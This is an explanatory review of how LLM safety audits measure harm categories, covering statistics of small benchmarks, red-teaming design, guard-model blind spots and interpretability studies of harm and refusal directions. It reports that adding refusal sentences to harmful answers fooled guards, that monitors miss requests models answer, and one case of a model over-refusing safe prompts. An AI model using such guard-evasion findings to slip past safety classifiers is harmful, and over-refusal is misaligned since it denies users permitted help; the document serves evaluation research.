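*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this calculation for eight test suites. Ruling out a 1% failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level takes 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. Ruling out a 0.1% rate takes nearly 3,000, more than the 2,100 in the largest suite. These totals cover all categories together. Ruling out a 1% failure rate separately in each of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories would take $44 \times 299 = 13{,}156$ prompts.

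These limits are also optimistic because they assume that the prompts are independent and representative of the category. Xie and colleagues reworded each SORRY-Bench prompt in 20 ways, which added 200 prompts per category but no new underlying requests. The rewordings test whether the model handles the same ten requests consistently, but they provide no evidence about requests missing from the benchmark.

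Asking the same question repeatedly can catch occasional failures, but it has a similar limit. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a test with three answers per prompt. All three were safe in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, and a small group of prompts caused most of the failures. Three answers are too few to show that a model reliably answers a prompt safely, since a model that fails 10% of the time will still give three safe answers 73% of the time ($0.9^3$).

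### False alarms among dozens of categories

Small samples also make some categories look weaker than they are. If a model fails on exactly 10% of requests in each of 44 categories, and an auditor tests each category with ten prompts, a given category has about a 7% chance of three or more failures. On average, about three categories will therefore show a failure rate of 30% or higher by chance, and about 15 will show no failures. The results would seem to show wide differences in safety coverage where none exist.

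Statistical tests don't remove the problem by themselves. With a 5% risk of a false alarm in each of 44 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{44} \approx 0.90$$

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. The threshold for each category here would be about 0.11%, which requires at least six failures in ten prompts. If one category had a true failure rate of 40%, four times the rate of the others, the audit would detect it only about 17% of the time.

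*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) applies the correction to only three comparisons, all planned in advance. The study measured how often risky content in a prompt persisted in the model's answer, and compared sexual content with each of three other categories. Sexual content persisted more often in all three comparisons, by 13.6 to 17.6 percentage points, and the differences remained statistically significant after the correction. The study also measured how often the answer was riskier than the prompt, but it does not rank the categories on this measure because the margins of error overlapped too much.

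An auditor can do less testing by using the first round to pick the few worst categories, then retesting only those with many new prompts. Categories that scored badly by chance will mostly score better in the second round. But a weak category that scored well by chance in the first round won't be retested unless something other than its score, such as an internal measurement, suggests a problem.

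### Searching for failures

Red-teaming starts from a goal. In human red-teaming, the organisers tell testers what to look for. The testers try to get harmful answers, and they or separate reviewers decide which attempts succeeded. In automated red-teaming, an attacking model writes prompts for the target model, a judge scores the answers, and the attacking model often uses the scores to write better prompts.

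Red teams can adapt to what they find, which a fixed test set can't do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts this as a key advantage over benchmarks, because red teams can design inputs to find a particular system's worst behaviour. They can also find failures that nobody predicted. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". One confirmed harmful answer shows that the failure can happen, regardless of the sample size.

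The number of failures red-teamers find in a category depends on how often they test it as well as how weak the model is there. If they make $n_c$ attempts in category $c$ and each succeeds with probability $p_c$, they will find about $n_c p_c$ failures. For example, 2,000 attempts to get help with cyberattacks at a 2% success rate will yield about 40 failures, while 100 attempts to get help with surveillance at a 20% success rate will yield about 20. The report will list twice as many failures for cyberattacks, although the model is ten times as likely to fail on each surveillance attempt.

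Dividing by the number of attempts helps only if everyone counts success the same way. Some studies count a harmful request as a success if any of many attempts works. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, Chouldechova and colleagues calculate a 98% chance that at least one of 392 attempts will work. A category with many attempts per request will therefore look far worse than one with few. OpenAI avoids this confusion for Astra by reporting results for different numbers of attempts. The model passes at a given number only if every attack fails.

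The instructions given to red-teamers also matter. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from a single open-ended line to several hundred words about one named risk. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An attacking model followed each of the 45 resulting versions against five open-weight models, making 22,500 attacks in total.

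For psychological harm, 20.7% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named only the broad area, 16.0% when they named a narrower one and 22.7% when they named a specific harm. For physical harm, the rate fell from 14.6% to 12.5% as the instructions became more specific. The effect was larger in some models. On GLM-5.2, physical harm attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time under the broadest instructions and about 5% under the other two. The same model could look almost three times as weak in one category, depending on the organisers' instructions. Some of that difference may arise because broad instructions let attackers pursue milder harms, and the success rate doesn't measure how bad an answer is.

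Feffer and colleagues also estimate that changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. They conclude that coverage is largely a design decision. But models may be weaker on some harms than on others, so this comparison is limited evidence for that conclusion. The differences within one kind of harm are better evidence, because those instructions differed only in how precisely they named the harm.

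*StepSafe* (2026), a project on stopping AI agents before they take a harmful step, gives a rare count of how red-teaming changes the mix of known failures. Red-teaming added 512 unsafe records of agent behaviour to the training data. The share of reporting faults grew 7.9 times and that of failures to respond to incidents 3.2 times, while the most common categories lost share. Reporting faults made up a larger share because people had looked harder for them, so comparing the data before and after red-teaming could wrongly suggest that agents had become worse at reporting. Even after red-teaming, the data barely covered environmental harm.

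Red-teamers can even out their effort by planning how many requests to give each category. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), tested three of Anthropic's Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests from ten categories. The average of about 780 requests per category is far more than most benchmarks have. The same five judge models reviewed every apparent success for all three targets, and at least four had to agree. *CART* (2026), an automated red-teaming system, arranges its tests in a grid with a row for each type of risk and a column for each of nine abilities that the tests use. Operators can see which combinations they haven't tried by looking for empty cells.

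### Harms without a category

An audit can show that a listed harm category has no prompts, but it can't show that a harm is missing from the list. If nobody has listed a harm, the audit contains no prompts about it and reports no rate for it. This problem, called taxonomy blindness, is worse than a small sample because the results give no sign of it. Adding more prompts to the existing categories doesn't help.

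*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with people who build and use red-teaming datasets. Several had reused existing datasets, along with the definitions of harm built into them. One had developed new tests from BeaverTails and its 14 categories. Another had fixed 22 categories before starting, to make the assessment systematic. According to the study, choosing categories in advance keeps the work aligned with its goals but may hide unexpected harms. When many teams use the same categories, agreement between their results is little evidence about the harms those categories leave out.

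Anthropic's system cards show how adding a test category can reveal a weakness. According to *Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances and split disordered eating from suicide and self-harm. Illegal substances were later the main reason Claude Mythos 5.1 did worse than an earlier Claude model on single harmful requests. Earlier tests may have included some drug-related prompts under other categories, but the published scores couldn't have shown this weakness.

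A benchmark can also include a category but test it with outdated prompts. Anthropic revised its tests of tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5 because methods of misuse had changed. Agent benchmarks have similar gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts agent risks into ten categories and rates benchmark coverage as low for environment and ecosystem risks and high for privacy and memory.

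Developers can fill a known gap with artificial prompts. For its voice model GPT-Live, OpenAI generated prompts to cover rare situations and converted them into speech, but someone still had to think of those situations. Open-ended red-teaming is better for finding harms that no one has listed, provided the organisers let testers report things that don't fit predefined categories.

### Judges with blind spots

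Even a complete taxonomy with thousands of prompts gives the wrong rates if the judge makes mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the true failure rate, $t$ the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly labels as harmful, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels as harmful. The rate that the audit reports will then be, on average,

$$R_{\text{reported}} = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally safe systems can appear to differ. The same can happen with two categories of harm in one model. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time on both fraud and self-harm, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in each. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers about fraud and 10% of those about self-harm, the reported failure rates will be 6.4% and 14%. An auditor who has people check a sample of the labels in each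 category can estimate $t$ and $f$ and use them to calculate the true failure rate. A single overall accuracy figure for the judge isn't enough to make this correction.

Some errors come from how developers train judges. Guard models learn from labeled prompts and answers, and Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited two widely used datasets of this kind in *When Refusal Looks Safe*. All 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuardMix are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labeled "harmful". Most refusals are harmless, so these labels may be mostly correct. But a guard trained on such data may learn to treat any answer that contains refusal language as safe, whatever else it contains.

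Feng and colleagues tested this by adding refusal sentences to answers that were already harmful. WildGuard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, had caught 67.4% of the original harmful answers. For 37.7% of those caught answers, at least one of three refusal sentences changed its verdict to harmless, whereas unrelated sentences had almost no effect. Two guards trained on data with a wider variety of safe answers were much less sensitive to the refusal sentences. Bugaud's results suggest that models also produce such mixed answers without any editing, since at least a tenth of the answers to election requests both refused and helped. A guard with this weakness would probably miss some of them, and the categories where models most often mix refusal with help would look safer than they are.

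Judges can also mistake harmless answers for harmful ones. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice questions, it began to answer harmful prompts with single letters. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

Guards that read only the user's request have a different blind spot. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) took 647 harmful requests and prepared versions of each that stated the same aim with varying directness. The open model Gemma 4 responded to each version eight times. With the least direct wording, it gave harmful help at least once for 340 of the requests. Karne then compared how often four guards flagged the requests that the model helped with at least once and how often they flagged the rest, which it refused or sidestepped every time.

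The guards flagged the refused requests more often. For all four guards combined, the ratio was above one in every category, from 1.13 for a small group of miscellaneous harms and 1.18 for cyberattacks to 1.84 for violence and weapons and 1.88 for misinformation. For individual guards, the ratio was below one in four of the 32 combinations of guard and category. Comparing requests within a category makes it less likely that the guards were simply catching the more serious harms, although severity can vary within a category too.

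This bias matters when auditors use a guard to pick harmful prompts from a larger collection. Gemma 4 refused or sidestepped 47% of Karne's indirectly worded requests. Among the requests Llama Guard 3 flagged, the figure would be about 85%, because that guard missed nearly all the requests the model answered. An audit based on the flagged requests would make the model look much safer than it was. It would also distort comparisons between categories, since the guards' bias was much stronger for misinformation than for cyberattacks.

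Better training data can reduce the problem. Karne retrained one of the guards, Qwen3Guard, on harmful and harmless requests at every level of directness. On held-out requests, it then flagged 89% of the answered ones, up from 24%. Two probes on Gemma 4's activations had the same problem as the guards. They flagged refused requests 3.2 times as often as answered ones, a wider gap than three of the four guards showed.

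## Does a model represent each kind of harm separately?

To find a poorly covered category from a model's activations, an auditor first needs to know whether the model uses one internal signal for all harms or a separate signal for each kind. If it uses one signal, prompts from a poorly covered category should produce a weaker signal than prompts from other categories, and the auditor could use a single direction in the activations for surveillance, fraud and weapons. If each kind of harm has its own signal, a direction built from fraud prompts would be little use for judging surveillance, and safety training on fraud might not change how the model responds to surveillance requests.

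Experiments on small open models suggest that the representations of different harms share a large common component, but that many also have a separate component that can change what the model does. Most of these experiments are less useful to an auditor than they could be, because they exclude the prompts or categories that the model fails to refuse.

### A taxonomy taken from usage policies

Much of this research relies on CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) introduced it to test a way of restoring safety that a model loses during fine-tuning. The questions fall into 11 categories, each with five subcategories of ten questions. The categories come from OpenAI's usage policies and Meta's policy for Llama 2. A language model without safety training helped write the questions.

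The categories are loosely defined. Weapons appear under both illegal activity and physical harm. Self-harm makes up only one-fifth of the physical harm category, and privacy violation includes both surveillance and location tracking. Some questions also fit their labels badly, such as the published example for "adult-themed humor", which is about drugging someone for sex.

A company may forbid a use without thinking that every instance of it is harmful, so CatQA's categories, which come from company usage policies, can include harmless requests. Its category "tailored financial advice" includes a question about using tax loopholes to pay less on retirement income, and "political campaigning" includes lobbying and partisan commentary.

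### Fifty-five probes and one main direction

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Each probe learned to separate ten harmful questions from ten prompts in Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. A probe's weights form a vector, so the researchers had 55 directions to compare at every layer of the model.

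They measured how many dimensions these directions really occupy. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the single direction that captures as much of the 55 vectors as possible, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. Each direction has a singular value $\sigma_k$, and $\sigma_k^2$ is the total squared length of the vectors along it. The first $m$ directions together hold a share $S(m)$ of the total:

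$$S(m) = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_m^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2}$$

The effective rank $K$ is the smallest $m$ for which this share reaches a chosen threshold $\tau$. If the squared singular values were 96, 3 and 1, for example, the first direction would hold 96% of the total. The effective rank would be 1 at a threshold of 95% and 2 at 99%.

At a 95% threshold, Shah and colleagues found an effective rank of 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. A probe trained on racial hate pointed in nearly the same direction as one trained on employment scams. The directions still differ somewhat. If 95% of a vector's squared length lies along the shared direction, the remaining part is $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$ times as long as the whole vector.

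It isn't clear how much of the agreement between the probes is due to harm. All the probes used Alpaca prompts as their harmless examples, and all 55 sample questions that Bhardwaj and colleagues published begin with "How can I". A direction that only separates such questions from Alpaca's more varied instructions would appear in every probe.

The probes also did much worse on new material. Their mean accuracy on held-out data from the same sources was 0.90, but each probe had only 20 prompts in total and kept a tenth of its data for testing, or about two prompts' worth. The researchers then combined the 55 probes into one classifier that used the highest of their scores, and tested it on 100 harmful prompts from another collection, HarmBench, and 100 school maths problems. This should have been easy, since maths problems look nothing like requests for help with a crime, but mean accuracy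 fell to 0.65, where guessing would give 0.50. The classifier did better on middle layers than on the first and last ones, where it tended to label harmful prompts as safe.

The model also represents information about a subcategory in more than one direction. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probes' mean accuracy was still about 0.87. The new probes again mostly shared one direction, which accounted for at least 84% of their squared length in every layer.

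If the unshared part of each probe reflected the kind of harm, probes for related subcategories would resemble each other. The researchers checked this by grouping the probes by similarity and comparing the groups with CatQA's 11 categories. Their measure, the adjusted Rand index, is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. It averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. Either the model doesn't divide harms the way company policies do, or it does, but ten questions per probe are too few to show it.

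The model didn't seem to depend much on these directions either. Removing all 55 only changed the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 89% to 91%, so Llama evidently has other mechanisms that lead it to refuse. Steering along the main direction did make answers safer.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

At first sight, the results of Joad and colleagues contradict this picture. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 types of refusal, using 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 benign ones for each type. They then compared the directions by cosine similarity:

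$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different types of refusal typically had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6 with each other, which suggests that they are distinct. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because directions computed from different prompts of the same type had an average cosine above 0.95.

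However, several of the 11 types aren't harms, including questions too incomplete to answer, requests for abilities the model lacks, and questions that treat the model as a person. Most of the low cosines involve these types. The four types drawn from SORRY-Bench (hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice) have cosines of 0.73 to 0.92 with one another.

Scaling every direction to length one puts both studies on the same scale. Based on the published cosines, a single direction can then account for about 61% of the total squared length for all 11 types and about 86% for the four from SORRY-Bench. Shah and colleagues' figure of at least 95% is higher, but both studies find that harms have a great deal in common. The difference comes mainly from including refusals that have nothing to do with harm.

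The studies also took activations from different tokens. Shah and colleagues used every token of a question, whereas Joad and colleagues used the token just before the model begins its answer. The activation at that token may reflect the upcoming response as well as the request. In a check that supports this, Joad and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts as requests for abilities the model lacks, keeping the same topics, and rebuilt the direction from the new prompts. Steering with the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited the model's own limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Although two of the six rewritings they tried had no such effect, the directions seem to track the reason for refusing more than the subject of the request.

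At the strength used for the main results, the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often a model refused, despite their different angles. Steering along any of them made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of benign ones. Much of that similarity is a ceiling effect, because refusal rates can hardly differ when the model refuses nearly everything. At less than a third of that strength, the direction for unqualified advice made Gemma refuse 82% of benign prompts, while the one for incomplete requests made it refuse 38%.

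Shared SAE features could also explain the similarity. For each type of refusal, Joad and colleagues ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones, and kept the top 1,000. They report that 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, appear in all 11 lists. That can't be quite right, because some pairs of lists in the same paper share fewer features than that, as few as 731. The overlap is still large, but it may overstate what the types have in common. Only a few features are active on any one token, so the lower-ranked features in each list could barely distinguish the two sets of prompts.

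The less common features seem to affect the wording of a refusal, such as a legal disclaimer or a short "I don't understand". In tests that suppressed refusals, directions taken from a single type often worked poorly on other types, which also suggests that refusal has several components. A signal common to all refusals would be of limited use in an audit because it could show that a model is about to refuse a request, but not which harm, if any, the model has detected.

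### Removing the shared part

The most direct test of whether a kind of harm has its own signal is to remove what it shares with other kinds and check whether the remainder has any effect. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) did this for CatQA's 11 categories in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*.

Their prompts have better controls than the earlier ones because each harmful prompt has a harmless partner with a similar topic and sentence form. For example, the researchers paired a question about using a stolen ID to claim someone's tax refund with one about claiming your own. They built 100 such pairs for each category, 20 per subcategory, and another set of 100 that mixes categories. For each set, they averaged the activations at the last token of the user's request, then subtracted the average for the harmless prompts from the average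 for the harmful ones.

The mixed set gives a general harm vector $v_g$, and each category gives its own vector $v_c$. To find the category residual $\tilde{v}_c$, they subtract the part of $v_c$ that lies along the general vector:

$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g, \qquad \hat{v}_g = \frac{v_g}{\|v_g\|}$$

Take an invented model whose activations have two numbers, with a general harm vector of $(3, 4)$. Its length is 5, so $\hat{v}_g = (0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose the vector for hate is $(5, 5)$. Its score along the general direction is $5 \times 0.6 + 5 \times 0.8 = 7$, so the shared part is $7 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6)$. Subtracting this leaves a residual of

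$$(5, 5) - (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

The residual is perpendicular to the general vector, since $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0$. Its length is 1, so most of the hate vector in this example is shared.

Suppose the vector for surveillance is $(1.5, 2)$. It points the same way as the general vector but is half as long, so its residual is $(0, 0)$. Yet its harm signal is much weaker than the one for hate, at 2.5 against 7. A residual shows how a category differs in kind but not how strong its signal is, so an auditor looking for weak coverage would also want the score along the general direction, which the subtraction removes.

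The researchers tested the residuals by adding them to the activations for ordinary Alpaca prompts. In one test, the model read a harmless instruction and answered whether it could cause harm. In the other, it responded to the instruction, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". They gave every residual the same length, set as a fraction of the general vector's. This makes the categories comparable, but a residual that is tiny in real prompts is added as strongly as a large one. The tests therefore show what a residual can do when amplified, which may be more than it does in the model's normal behaviour.

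The residual for hate, harassment and violence and the one for adult content did most to make harmless instructions seem harmful, in all three models. Child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and the other five categories had little or none. The three models put the categories in nearly the same order. Park and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical:

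| Models compared | Order by judged harm | Order by refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The models were less similar in which residuals cause refusals. With only 11 categories, a correlation of 0.59 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Adult content caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that models learn similar ideas of harm from similar text, while each company trains refusal differently.

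Within each model, residuals that raised harm judgments more also tended to cause more refusals, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. But in Qwen, the hate residual raised the share of harmless instructions judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points and made the model refuse only 1.0% of the instructions. The illegal activity residual raised harm judgments by just 5.1 points but caused refusals in 7.1% of cases. With about 100 prompts per test, those refusal rates amount to roughly one prompt and seven, so the ranking of the two categories by refusals is uncertain. The gap between judgment and refusal for hate is far too large to be chance, so harm recognition and refusal must be at least partly separate.

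The hate residual's strong effect may come from its subject matter. In one of the hate pairs, the harmful prompt asks for a post mocking an ethnic group as subhuman, and the harmless one asks for a post celebrating the group's contributions. Contempt makes the first request harmful, so a direction that represents contempt will look like a direction for harm. Stolen and genuine tax refunds involve much the same subject matter, so the fraud residual might represent something like "tax paperwork", which isn't dangerous. This would explain why some residuals seem harmful and others don't, even if the model represents hate no better than fraud.

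A final experiment shows that the shared and separate parts interact. Adding a residual at one layer usually moved the activations in later layers towards the general harm vector, more than adding random perpendicular directions did. A category can therefore contribute to the shared signal through a part that looks unrelated to it at first. Measuring harm at a single layer can miss this, because a category with a weak general signal there may have a stronger one in later layers.

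### Separate harms feeding a shared refusal

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) suggests that refusal may depend on some features shared across all the harm categories studied and others specific to certain categories. For each category, the researchers selected the 20 SAE features that seemed to matter most for refusal in Gemma-2-2B, and did the same for Llama-3.1-8B. Seven features appeared in every category's list for Gemma, and ten did for Llama. The rest appeared in only some of the lists.

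In controlled tests that suppressed refusals, interfering with the common features had a much larger effect than interfering with those specific to a category, even in that category. In Llama, the specific features had little effect on their own. The specific features matter indirectly, by helping to activate the common ones. When the researchers damped the specific features, the activity of the common features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Damping a much larger set of random features reduced it by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

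On this account, a model has many detectors for particular harms, such as violence or drugs, and they feed a small set of features that trigger refusal. Several categories of harm share intermediate features for ideas such as "legal terminology" and "consequences". A category that safety training covers poorly might then have a poor detector, or a good detector that is weakly connected to the refusal features.

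The selection method favours this conclusion to some extent. Yeo and colleagues chose their final 20 features from a pool of ten per layer, all close to the model's overall refusal direction. Features that represent a harm but have little connection to refusal would rarely enter that pool. An auditor could need those features to examine a category the model recognises but seldom refuses.

### Training on one harm and testing on another

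If harms share much of their internal signal, safety training on one should spread to others, though perhaps not completely. López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model on political refusals, and its refusals spread to other harms, but the model also refused most safe prompts that sounded dangerous.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tested the idea more systematically. They started with a version of Mistral-7B trained for helpfulness but not safety, which gave unsafe responses more than 90% of the time. They then trained copies of it on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered a broad range of harms for some copies, and only harassment or only illegal acts for others. The researchers repeated this for four sets of ethical principles, which guided a larger model as it wrote the safe answers.

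They also removed overlapping examples. The harassment set contained nothing about weapons, and the illegal set contained nothing about misinformation, so each narrow model had a category missing from its training set. All eight narrow models became much safer, both in general and in the missing category. The one that improved least still gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. None was as safe as the corresponding model with broad training.

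This is good evidence that a few hundred examples of one harm can help with others, but weaker evidence about the gaps in a commercial model, which has already had broad training. A model that fails on more than 90% of harmful requests can improve a lot with any safety training, while removing the last few percentage points of failures in a neglected category may need examples from that category.

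*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports partial transfer. Safety training on direct harm alone raised refusals on a held-out test of biased requests to 73.4%. Training on bias alone raised refusals to 78.5% on one test of direct harm, but only to 25.6% on another that was in none of the training data. Transfer was weaker between tasks than between kinds of harm. Grounding is the task of locating the thing in an image that a phrase refers to, and a harmful request might ask a model to pick out a person based on a stereotype. Safety training on questions about images barely changed how often the model refused harmful grounding requests. An auditor who looked only at categories of harm would miss this gap.

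### The prompts these studies leave out

Of CatQA's 11 categories, Yeo and colleagues studied only the seven whose prompts their models refused more than 80% of the time. They found that the models didn't consistently treat the other four as harmful, which made those categories less informative about how refusal works. Excluding them made sense for that purpose, but an audit should include them because they are the most likely to contain gaps. The table shows which categories Yeo and colleagues selected, alongside the effect that Park and colleagues found for each category's residual.

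| Category | Refused more than 80% of the time | Effect of its residual on judged harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | Yes | Large |
| Adult content | Yes | Large |
| Child abuse | Yes | Small |
| Physical harm | Yes | Small |
| Illegal activity | Yes | Small |
| Privacy violation | No | Small |
| Economic harm | Yes | Little or none |
| Fraud and deception | Yes | Little or none |
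| Malware | No | Little or none |
| Political campaigning | No | Little or none |
| Tailored financial advice | No | Little or none |

A weak residual may be a warning sign that models refuse a category less often, but the evidence is only suggestive. Although three of the four less-refused categories have weak residuals, four categories chosen at random would include at least three of the five weakest about 20% of the time. Economic harm and fraud also have weak residuals, and models refuse them reliably, presumably through the shared signal. The two studies also used different models.

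Of the four categories, a low refusal rate is more likely to be a real gap in safety training for ransomware and secretly tracking someone, because a model usually shouldn't answer those questions. Questions about minimising tax or writing partisan commentary may deserve an answer. Probe accuracy doesn't reveal these differences. Shah and colleagues' probes were about equally accurate in all 55 subcategories on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models that Yeo and colleagues used.

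The residual study has a similar filter at the level of single prompts. Park and colleagues kept a pair only if the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 95 of 100 fraud prompts and 55 of 100 surveillance prompts. In both categories, the refused prompts score 12 on average along the general harm direction and the answered ones score 6. The averages over all the prompts reveal the difference:

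$$0.95 \times 12 + 0.05 \times 6 = 11.7 \qquad\qquad 0.55 \times 12 + 0.45 \times 6 = 9.3$$

If the researchers keep only the prompts the model refused, both categories score 12 and the gap between them disappears. Joad and colleagues applied the same filter when they chose their SAE features. The filter needs graded answers from every category, so neither method can give an early warning with little effort.

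The filter may also change what a category contains. To collect 100 refused prompts about financial advice, a researcher has to find requests bad enough that the model refuses them, and these are unlikely to be typical. One of Park and colleagues' examples is a request for a plan to put all of a person's savings into a single meme stock "for a sure win".

An audit could avoid the filter by building the general harm direction from categories the model already handles well and scoring every prompt in the category under test, whether or not the model refuses it. Each part of this method already exists. Park and colleagues' matched pairs keep topic and sentence form from being mistaken for harm, and Shah and colleagues used CatQA's questions without checking whether the model refused them.

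## Does the model miss the harm, or see it and answer anyway?

Refusal rates alone can't show whether a model missed a harm or recognised it and helped anyway. A model can recognise the harm in a request or miss it, and in either case it can refuse or answer. Each of these four outcomes calls for different work from the developer.

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm recognised** | Check that the refusal survives rewording and later training | Strengthen the link from recognition to refusal, or confirm that the policy allows the answer |
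| **Harm not recognised** | Add matched harmful and harmless prompts, so that the model stops reacting to alarming words | Add training examples of the harm |

The two kinds of harmful answer are the hardest to tell apart. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of requests written in code, tried to separate them with a probe but withdrew the attempt because the probe was unreliable.

When a model recognises a harm but answers anyway, one possible fix is to couple its harmfulness direction to its refusal direction, as *HARC* (2026) proposes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions diverge most in the late layers. Where they are nearly perpendicular, a prompt can activate one without the other.

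### Two categories with the same refusal rate

In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests about emotional manipulation and 60 of 100 about covert tracking. For each request, an auditor reads a harm score from the model's activations. The auditor counts the model as recognizing the harm if the score is above a cutoff set on categories the model already handles well.

| Outcome | Emotional manipulation | Covert tracking |
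|---|---|---|
| Recognised and refused | 58 | 59 |
| Recognised and answered | 4 | 37 |
| Not recognised, refused | 2 | 1 |
| Not recognised, answered | 36 | 3 |

Let $q$ be the share of requests the model recognises as harmful, $a$ its refusal rate on those, and $b$ its refusal rate on the rest. The overall refusal rate is

$$R = qa + (1-q)b$$

For manipulation this is $0.62 \times 0.935 + 0.38 \times 0.053 \approx 0.60$, and for tracking it is $0.96 \times 0.615 + 0.04 \times 0.25 \approx 0.60$.

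The two categories need different repairs, but the model refuses 60% of requests in both, so a developer who saw only the refusal rates could easily choose the wrong one. If new examples raised recognition of manipulation to 96% and nothing else changed, the refusal rate would rise to about 90%. Making the model refuse every manipulation request it already recognises would raise the rate only to 64%. For tracking, perfect recognition would raise the refusal rate only to 61%, while refusing recognised requests as reliably as in the manipulation category would raise it to 91%.

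### Harm at one token, refusal at another

The diagnosis needs a harm score that doesn't simply follow the model's decision to refuse. If it did, every harmful request the model answered would look like one it hadn't recognised as harmful. The main evidence that such a score exists comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

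Software wraps each request to a chat model in a template, which usually adds a few tokens after the user's words. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template, just before the model begins its answer. The model has read the whole request by the time it reaches either token, so activations at either could carry information about harm, refusal or both.

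At each token, the researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average the model's mistakes resembled more. One way they measured this was to subtract one cosine similarity from the other:

$$\Delta(x) = \cos(x, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(x, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

A positive score means that the activation $x$ is closer to the refused harmful requests than to the answered harmless ones. At the last instruction token, the activations grouped by harm, so harmful requests that the model answered still tended to resemble refused harmful ones, and harmless requests that it refused tended to resemble answered harmless ones. At the last template token, the activations instead grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring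 tokens, and only the last instruction token separated both kinds of mistake correctly by harm in all three models.

On this reading, a model can refuse a harmless request even though its activations group that request with other harmless ones. But the researchers acknowledge another possible explanation for the grouping at the template token. The activations there might still represent harm, and the model might make its mistakes because it has misjudged the request by that point.

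### The reply-inversion test

Steering an ordinary request along either direction makes the model refuse, so refusals can't show which direction represents harm. The reply-inversion test separates the two by replacing the request with a question about whether what the user wants to do could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so judging the request harmful requires a word of agreement, while a tendency to refuse favours "No".

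For a harmless request such as baking a cake, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The conference slides by Zhao and colleagues also include a harmful request, to make a bomb. In that case, steering away from harmfulness changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction.

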